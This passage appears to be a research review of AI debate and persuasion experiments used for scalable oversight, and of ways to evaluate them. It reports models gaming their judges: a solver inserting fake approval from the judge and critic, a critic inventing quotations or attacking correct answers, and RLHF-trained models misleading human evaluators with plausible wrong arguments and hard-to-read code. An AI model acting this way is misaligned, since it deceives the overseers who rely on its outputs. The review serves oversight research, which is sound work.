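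They also did not test the translations on people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging but does not show that anyone can check them more accurately. The translator only has to reach the same answer as the solver, so it may justify the answer in a way the solver never considered. A reader could then verify the answer and still be wrong about how the system found it. By contrast, a proof checker could confirm every step in the readable edition of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

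### Debate before a frozen judge

Prover-verifier games require correct answers to reward the prover and train the verifier, whereas training debaters requires only the judge's verdicts. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training did. Its debaters argued about stories from the same collection used in the human experiments, and each had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

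In an experiment published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether debate improves a model's own answers. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a judge decides whether her final answer is correct. Alice and Bob are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which does not learn during training. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the test problems, slightly more than the debaters do at first, but they soon overtake it.

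The researchers kept the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure its results. They compared debate with training Alice alone before the same judge and with training her directly on the correct answers, which should give close to the best achievable result.

When Alice trained alone, the judge gave her more and more reward, but her accuracy rose to a peak and then fell because she had learned to exploit the judge. In one problem she solved late in training, a secretary receives nine numbered letters in order during the day, each on top of the pile, and types the top letter whenever there is time. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch if the secretary has already typed letter 8. Alice assumes that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, and gets 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type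 other letters before letter 9 arrives, so the correct answer is 704.

Her solution then adds imagined comments from Bob, who finds no flaws, and from the judge, who finds the logic clean. The real judge repeated her assumption and accepted the answer. Each step of her argument about the letters is easy to understand, but a reader has to think of an omitted possibility to see that it is wrong. When Alice was 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial.

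With Bob present, Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the correct answers. In one debate, Alice claims that the smallest possible value of an expression is about 15.86. Bob's reply, which is under 100 words, gives the judge one specific thing to check. He says this value is impossible because it would require an equation to have three positive solutions when it has only one. He is right (the true minimum is about 15.97), and the judge rules against Alice.

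Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues summarise this as debate recovering 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The share of the gap that debate recovered sounds larger than the actual improvement, which is about two percentage points. The share is also sensitive to small changes in the 77.3%, which comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point lower, debate would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point higher, 37%. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

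They rightly consider it more important that accuracy stayed high. Developers who don't know the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so they cannot stop training then. With debate, training past that point would reduce accuracy much less.

Two simpler ways of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions side by side, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster. When she had to write in short numbered steps, which look easy to check, she still misled the judge, and her accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster than without this requirement.

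### The critic's 150 words

Debate worked only after the researchers gave Bob a word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, his criticisms grew much longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense because a judge who rejects nearly everything rewards Alice almost equally for correct and wrong answers.

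The researchers therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. Training was stable under all three limits, and peak accuracy was similar. The limit applied only to what the judge could read, so Bob could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy did not fall.

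A short limit favours objections that are quick to state, such as pointing out an arithmetic mistake or a skipped step, over those that need background. The researchers acknowledge that it may stop Bob from explaining a subtle error clearly enough to help the judge. This would matter more with human judges, who may need explanations as long as those in Barnes and Christiano's iceberg debate. Bob can leave out such explanations because the judge can already do a good deal of mathematics.

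Bob's instructions had little effect because his reward depended only on beating Alice. Some versions told him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while others told him to make the strongest case against Alice. He learned the same habits under both. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He pointed out real gaps, but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real.

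Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of rewarding Bob for the truth. He learned to assess Alice's answers well when he earned points for correctly saying whether they were right, but he improved slowly when he earned points only for convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

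A second team ran similar experiments at about the same time, with less reassuring results. Their proposer's answers also improved, but their critic learned to attack correct answers with harsh, empty objections, and the judge increasingly rejected those answers. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then condemn it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

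Answers can improve even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on differences in reward. In a made-up example, the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. The proposer still earns more reward on average by being correct, but a person who relied on the judge's verdicts would discard nearly every answer.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, so the team limited its reasoning to make the task harder. The length of the criticism may also have mattered, since the other team's critic could write several times as much as Bob. Both critics were rewarded for getting answers rejected and had the last word, so these features alone cannot explain the difference.

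### Judges who check and judges who summarise

Some judges benefit much more from a critic than others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, compares five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposes a solution and defends it before a weaker judge. In debate, a critic also says whether it agrees and why, so unlike Bob, it can endorse the solution. The experiment trained no models, so it measures only how a critic affects verdicts.

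The researchers scored judges on how well they accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones, weighting the two equally. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had worked something out for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
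| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. The first of them also shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

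In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to verify. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often just summarised what each side had said. The critic's presence could even make the judge less careful, as if someone else had already done the checking.

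Two conditions fit the results, but both held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few for a general rule. The distinction is still useful for human judges, because a judge who fully understands a criticism may simply report it, and a clearer explanation would not fix this.

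Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from giving Alice a rebuttal in their main experiment. But a rebuttal helped considerably when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the weakened judge, and Alice's reply seems to have drawn the judge's attention back to the mathematics. Rebuttals may therefore be most useful to judges who would otherwise believe the critic without checking.

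### Experts who may change their minds

If weak judges cannot settle disputes between experts, the experts could try to settle them first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) adapts this idea from human mediation. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. On each turn, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the exchange and answers the question.

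The researchers tested the method on 620 expert-level questions on which one model was right and the other was wrong. These are the averages across their main comparisons:

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both experts argue independently | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert's first answer | 64.6% |

In debate, the judges did about as well as if they had picked one of the two experts at random. They did clearly better with disagreement resolution, but always accepting the stronger expert's first answer would have worked slightly better still, though that would require knowing which expert was stronger. Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate averaged 21.3 points for one pair of experts and 4.3 for the other. With the second pair, the stronger judges did better with debate.

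The experts reached agreement in 607 cases, and the judge adopted their answer in 605 of them, so it barely checked the consensus that Jiang and colleagues describe it as verifying. The method therefore improves accuracy mostly by removing the need for the judge to understand the arguments. The experts sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap.

This may be reasonable if the experts are honest, as the researchers assume. They tested the method without training any model on it. If developers rewarded experts for reaching an agreement that the judge accepts, the experts could learn to agree on whatever is most convenient. Irving and colleagues made debaters rivals because of this danger.

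### What happens when the judge learns too

Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits compared debate with random pixels but not with consultancy. A 2026 follow-up added this comparison. The judge saw four of an image's 36 cells. The consultant or first debater said what the image showed and chose cells to support that claim. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four cells.

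When the judge was trained only on random cells and then frozen, better consultants gave worse answers on all six sets of images, because they were better at finding cells that misled the judge. Debate stayed about as accurate as before, but it was barely better than showing the judge many random selections and combining its answers. The opponent therefore mainly protected the judge from manipulation and added little useful evidence.

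The researchers then trained the judge on the cells that skilled players chose, with the correct label each time. Debate lost its advantage and did about as well as the other method. Judges that could see the first player's claim learned mostly to believe it. This is a sensible strategy, because the claims become more reliable once the judge can catch enough lies.

Part of debate's benefit in the mathematics experiments may also come from using a judge that cannot adapt. Inventing approval from the judge worked for Alice throughout training because the judge never learned to discount it. A person would probably become suspicious after seeing a few such solutions. But training a judge requires correct answers, and a judge trained on easy questions may learn to trust debaters who are less reliable on hard ones. The image task is also very simple, and its players searched for the best cells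 instead of writing arguments.

### Whether a model can stand in for a human reader

The best evidence that a small model can stand in for human readers comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a model to write solutions that would convince a small verifier. To their surprise, the solutions also became easier for people to check. A small model and a hurried person both seem to benefit from complete steps in a sensible order. But the problems were school arithmetic, which adults can solve themselves with a little more time. The result shows that the training made familiar reasoning quicker to check, but not whether people could learn to follow reasoning that was previously beyond them.

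The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment was also not much weaker than the debaters. Its design and training were similar to theirs, so they could rely on terms and shortcuts it had also learned in training. Kenton and colleagues warn that debates between superhuman AI systems with a human judge may fail in quite different ways. They also suggest that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make their experiment more realistic.

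People share some of the judge's weaknesses. Parrish and colleagues' readers slightly favoured longer arguments, and needless jargon swayed the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment. People probably don't share others, such as accepting a solution because it includes a fake endorsement from the judge. Experiments with a model judge can therefore show that training finds and exploits weaknesses, but not which weaknesses people have. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same debates from early and late in training and see whether they are worse at judging the later ones. None of the debate experiments with model judges did this.

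In the plan that Kenton and colleagues describe, people would design the rules, audit the results and revise the method, but they wouldn't judge individual debates. Since developers would use only Alice's first answer, Bob could lie as long as his attacks made that answer better. The auditors would still have to recognise when a critic had stopped finding errors and started exploiting the judge. That was fairly easy in this experiment because the critic used capital letters and invented quotations. It would be much harder if the critic's false objections were as subtle as the mistake about the gallons of paint.

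## Persuasion studies: how AI changes minds when nobody argues back

In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues concede that rewarding a system for being as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They reply that a debater has an opponent who gains by pointing out its flaws, and that systems trained without debate can already learn to fool whatever assigns their reward. The judge could also penalise a debater for any misleading statement the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

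Their reply relies on the opponent, so it helps to know what a persuasive system does without one. Most experiments on AI persuasion include no opponent, which makes them close to consultancy. In the largest recent experiment on debate, consultancy left people more confident but no more accurate.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell listeners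 whether their partner was a person or an AI. They instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion beyond the comparison group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
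| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching gave them another eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The last row compares them with AI in the same experiment. By that measure, AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching.

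The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners rated both the strength of its arguments and their own learning about 12 points lower, and their sense of being understood 7 points lower. This suggests that AI had been winning mainly through the information it supplied. But the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

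The fourth experiment measured donations. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

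These effects faded. Among listeners who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is somewhat reassuring about elections but less so about debates, because a judge gives a verdict within minutes and training would reward the effect at its peak.

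### How accuracy changed as persuasion rose

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, examined what makes a model persuasive. The researchers had 19 models argue for 707 political positions with 76,977 British adults. They used an AI fact-checker to rate 466,769 of the models' claims, and on a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

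The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Giving plenty of facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual listener added less than half a point on average.

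The fact-checker rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

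One part of the study comes close to training a debater without an opponent. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and showed the listener the highest-scoring one. In two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy is small, but choosing the best of a dozen or so replies is a limited search for persuasive ones.

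In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the study. A listener in those conditions therefore encountered about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. They take this as evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Perhaps a model that has to supply more facts runs short of ones it can get right. Rewarding persuasion could then increase errors even if they don't make the model more persuasive, because listeners don't penalise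 them.

### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

The models in those experiments were instructed to persuade. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training for human approval could make models misleading without such an instruction. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run their own tests.

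During training, the reward came from automatic substitutes for the evaluators. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

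| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the outputs were barely more correct. With the first reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

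Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Training made them easier to follow but also more misleading, because they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to follow, with fewer self-contained parts and more tangled logic. This helped the model, because evaluators gave up on reading the programs and relied on tests that the programs could pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

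Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how typical this training was. They found that the software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could not reward the model for being correct, and it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

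They then repeated the training with one of the two reward models, and gave both that model and the story model the full text. They also switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, instead of stagnating while the reward went up. When they removed the full text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the set-up. They did not ask people to evaluate the new outputs.

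*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say shortened inputs are common in practice and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The critique does not undermine the human evaluations, which showed that people accepted more wrong answers after this training. But the study is weak evidence about how often well-run training has this effect. It is better evidence about what happens when a reward cannot depend on the truth because whoever assigns it has no way to check. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although the software also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and a strict limit on program length may explain some of the programs' tangled logic.

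### More claims than a listener can check

In the 2026 experiments, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. At 37 claims per conversation, the AI made roughly one claim every 23 seconds, and participants also had to read the rest of the text and write replies. Even if they could understand each claim, nobody could check them all in that time.

Listeners also had little sense of which claims to doubt. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

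However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise that implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

A less worrying interpretation is that people learned relevant facts, understood them and sensibly changed their minds. Most of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate, after all. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that matters to the listener, or listeners may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with good judgement if the claims are true, but under the third, padding would help a debater persuade people.

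An experiment on conspiracy theories gives some reason to think that content matters as well as quantity. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. An AI fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories false. When the model was allowed to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9, so the truth had no clear advantage. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6.

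The model made about 12 substantive claims per conversation with or without this instruction, so the drop did not come from making fewer claims. Nor did it depend on listeners detecting lies, because a model limited to accurate claims has much less to say for a false theory than against it. In politics, both sides can usually find true facts that help them, which may be why fabrication added nothing in the 2025 study. Belief in mostly false theories still rose under the restriction, either because some false claims remained or because true ones gave a misleading impression.

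Costello and colleagues also tested something resembling an opponent. After the model had argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This partly supports the 2018 reply. However, the correction came last, nobody defended the theory against it, and the researchers had told participants whom to believe, whereas a debater has to earn that trust while the other side is still arguing.

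An opponent could pick out one false claim among the 37 for the listener to check, but it could also add 37 claims of its own. Google DeepMind's debate experiments needed word limits to stop the critic from winning by length, and the persuasion results suggest that debates judged by people might need them too.

To separate the two interpretations, researchers would have to vary the number of claims and their quality independently, on questions with known answers. Some participants could read ten strong claims, and others the same ten with 25 trivial ones added. If the longer text was more persuasive, people would be responding to quantity. Another group could read the same text with a search engine and as much time as they liked. Persuasion by good information should persist under these conditions, while persuasion that depends on a lack of time should shrink, especially when the text argues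 for a false answer. Researchers could also ask participants to explain the arguments afterwards and apply them to a new question. Participants' own ratings of how much they learned can't replace this test, since such ratings were as high for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones.

### Opinions without a right answer

Most of these results concern opinions about policy, for which there is no ground truth. If someone's support for a tax rises by ten points, fact-checking can show whether the claims they heard were accurate, but not whether their new view is better. A large shift in opinion is therefore evidence of influence, but not by itself of deception. The people being persuaded were also paid volunteers chatting by text with strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

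Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion with a quiz, where answers can be marked right or wrong. A human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer each quiz taker towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers and human persuaders could both earn money by succeeding. Quiz takers followed Claude to the right answer 88.6% of the time and to the wrong one 45.7% of the time, compared with 85.1% and 35.4% for human persuaders.

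Claude was therefore more persuasive in both directions, but its advantage was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer. At these rates, if a persuader were equally likely to argue for either side, quiz takers would be right about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with a person. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not, so some quiz takers may have learned to distrust Claude.

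## How to evaluate a persuasive AI when people are the judges

In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, but it also made answers less accurate. A test that measured only persuasion would not have detected the loss of accuracy. IBM's tests of Project Debater had the same limitation.

### What the audience decided in 2019

On 11 February 2019 in San Francisco, Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschool, against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championships. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare and up to ten minutes to speak. The audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes between the two polls won.

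*IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) reports that support for the motion fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. VentureBeat (2019) called it a draw because 17% had changed their minds on each side, but the 17-point fall in support and the 17-point rise in opposition describe the same movement away from the motion.

Even the correct totals don't show how many people changed sides. Government Technology reports that 416 people voted both times, so the net shift toward Natarajan was about 71 people. The percentages would be the same whether 71 people went over to Natarajan and nobody else moved, or 104 went over to Natarajan and 33 went over to Project Debater.

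The starting point also favoured Natarajan. Slonim and colleagues point out that Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the audience, while he could win over up to 87%. If each speaker had persuaded one in five of the people who did not already agree with them, support for the motion would have dropped from 79% to about 67%, and Natarajan would have won although the two were equally persuasive.

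Even a fairer vote would not have shown whether the audience had moved closer to the truth, because nobody had established whether governments should subsidise preschool. IBM did not claim otherwise, and Aya Soffer, one of its vice presidents, told a reporter that in debate "there's no right or wrong answer". The vote also did not directly measure factual accuracy. iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* reported that the system quoted a 1972 speech by the Australian politician Gough Whitlam and dated it to 1973. That mistake was trivial, but even a serious one would have counted against Project Debater only if listeners had noticed it and cared.

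Almost 60% of the audience said Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge, and 20% chose Natarajan (Synced, 2019), so people felt they had learned more from the side they were moving away from. A listener can pick up facts from one speaker and still prefer the other's reasoning. But people's sense of having learned something is a poor guide to whether what they learned was accurate, as the persuasion experiments showed. A short quiz on preschool research before and after the debate would have measured what people learned.

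Project Debater had also debated twice in 2018, winning one debate and almost tying the other, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. Three debates are too few to evaluate a system, so Slonim and colleagues also collected ratings on 78 motions. Online raters read up to nine opening speeches per motion without knowing their source. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening for its side. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic system and somewhat lower than expert human debaters. In a second test, 20 raters read three speeches from a debate and rated whether the first speaker was performing decently. Project Debater averaged at least 4 on 50 of the 78 motions.

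IBM wanted to track its system's progress, and these ratings do that better than a single vote. But two excellent speeches on opposite sides of a factual question can both earn a 5, even though at least one of them argues for something false.

### Measures that show where people end up

An oversight test needs questions with known answers. The basic measure is the judges' accuracy after the debate, compared with the accuracy of people who had no help. Experimenters can get this baseline by asking the judges before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, or by asking a separate group. Asking the judges beforehand shows which of them changed their minds. Having a separate group answer twice, with a pause but no debate in between, shows how many people would have changed their answers anyway.

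The second comparison, with consultancy, works only if the consultant defends true and false answers equally often. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time with an honest consultant and 50% with a dishonest one. Consultancy then scores 70%, so a debate format that reaches 75% improves judges' accuracy. If the experimenters had tested only honest consultants, the same format would appear to reduce accuracy.

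When one debater defends the true answer and the other a false one, the honest debater's win rate equals judge accuracy. It can still mislead if one debater is more skilled. Suppose a strong model debates a weak one, and the strong model wins 90% of debates when it is honest. Judges may favour the truth, or they may simply favour the strong model, so the experimenters have to swap the sides. If skill multiplies a debater's odds of winning by the same factor on either side, they can cancel it out:

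honest debater's odds at equal skill = √(odds when the strong model is honest × odds when the weak model is honest)

If the weak model wins 60% of the time when it is honest, the odds are √(9 × 1.5), or about 3.7 to 1, a win rate of 79%. If it wins only 10% of the time, the odds are √(9 × 1/9), or 1 to 1. In that case, the judges are just picking the stronger debater. Carro and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using one model for both debaters. They also generated both sides' arguments for each round at the same time and showed every debate in both orders, so neither side gained from speaking last.

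An evaluation should count the judges who switch from wrong to right separately from those who switch from right to wrong. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the change in accuracy, and adding them gives the amount of persuasion.

Finally, judges' confidence should match their accuracy. Judges who say they are 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. Checking this requires judges to state a probability. Carro and colleagues instead used a scale from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). Those ratings can show whether more confident judges are right more often, but not whether a particular judge is overconfident, because someone guessing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right but might reasonably report a confidence of 0.

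If judges state how likely they are to be right, experimenters can score them by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Judges who are right 60% of the time average 0.24 if they always say 60%, 0.25 if they always say 50%, and 0.33 if they always say 90%. A persuasive system that raises judges' confidence without changing their accuracy therefore worsens this score, but the audience vote would stay the same.

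### Two models and 200 judges each

The measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose 200 people answer a question, half of them correctly, and then judge a debate in which model A argues both sides. Another 200 people, half of whom were also right at first, judge a debate between two copies of a newer model, B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 100 | 100 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 20 | 30 |
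| Changed from wrong to right | 45 | 60 |
| Right at the end | 125 (62.5%) | 130 (65%) |
| Changes of mind | 65 | 90 |
| Share of changes toward the truth | 69% | 67% |

B changes 38% more minds than A, but accuracy is only 2.5 points higher with B, and a slightly smaller share of the changes are toward the truth. A developer could truthfully announce that B is 38% more persuasive, and a reader might take that as progress in oversight.

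Model B still looks slightly better overall, but only because half the judges started out wrong. Model A misled 20% of the judges who were right and corrected 45% of those who were wrong, while B misled 30% and corrected 60%. If these rates stay the same and a share *p* of judges is right at first, then

accuracy after A = 0.80*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*)

accuracy after B = 0.70*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*)

The two models produce equally accurate judges when *p* is 60%, and A produces more accurate judges above that. If more than about 69% of judges are right at first, both models make the judges less accurate than they were without a debate. A system that helps people with unfamiliar questions could therefore make them less accurate on questions they mostly understand, so an evaluation should report both rates instead of one accuracy figure.

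The example is also too small to compare the models' accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from about −7 to +12 points. The rise in the share of judges who changed their mind, from 32.5% to 45%, is statistically significant. An experiment of this size would therefore show that B is more persuasive, but not whether it makes judges more accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2.5-point difference, an experiment would need about 5,800 judges per model. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people in total, but they were looking for a much larger effect.

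### Testing whether judges understood

Judges can be right because they followed the argument or because the honest debater sounded calmer, and a debater can learn to sound calm during training. Four kinds of test could help distinguish between these judges. Carro and colleagues tried one, the related-question test, in debates before human judges. The other three are proposals, although existing experiments contain parts of them.

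One of Carro and colleagues' topics can illustrate all four. Its true statement is that the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor, produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and its false statement is that the reactor never generated a plasma or sustained fusion.

To test comprehension, judges could be asked after the verdict to restate the point that decided it, in their own words and without the transcript. "It can't have released that energy if it never sustained fusion" would pass, but "The first debater had better numbers" would not. Someone who doesn't know which side the judge chose would mark the answers against a key written in advance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges explained their verdicts in writing, and those explanations could be used in such a test. But an explanation written to justify a verdict can leave out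 what caused it.

Experimenters could also list the debaters' claims and ask the judge which one the debaters still disagreed about at the end. In this example, the right answer is whether the reactor ever sustained fusion, not whether fusion would make a good source of electricity. This measures whether the judge followed the debate, separately from whether they decided it correctly. With ten claims on the list, a judge who guessed would be right 10% of the time, compared with 50% for a verdict between two answers.

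The related question tests whether judges can use what they learned. In Carro and colleagues' version, people answered the debate question beforehand, not the related one, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well they would have done on the related question without reading anything. A separate group could answer it without reading anything to provide that measure. A stricter question would also require judges to use the reasoning, not just the conclusion. For example, if another reactor released 80 megajoules but consumed 200, would that show that fusion can power a city?

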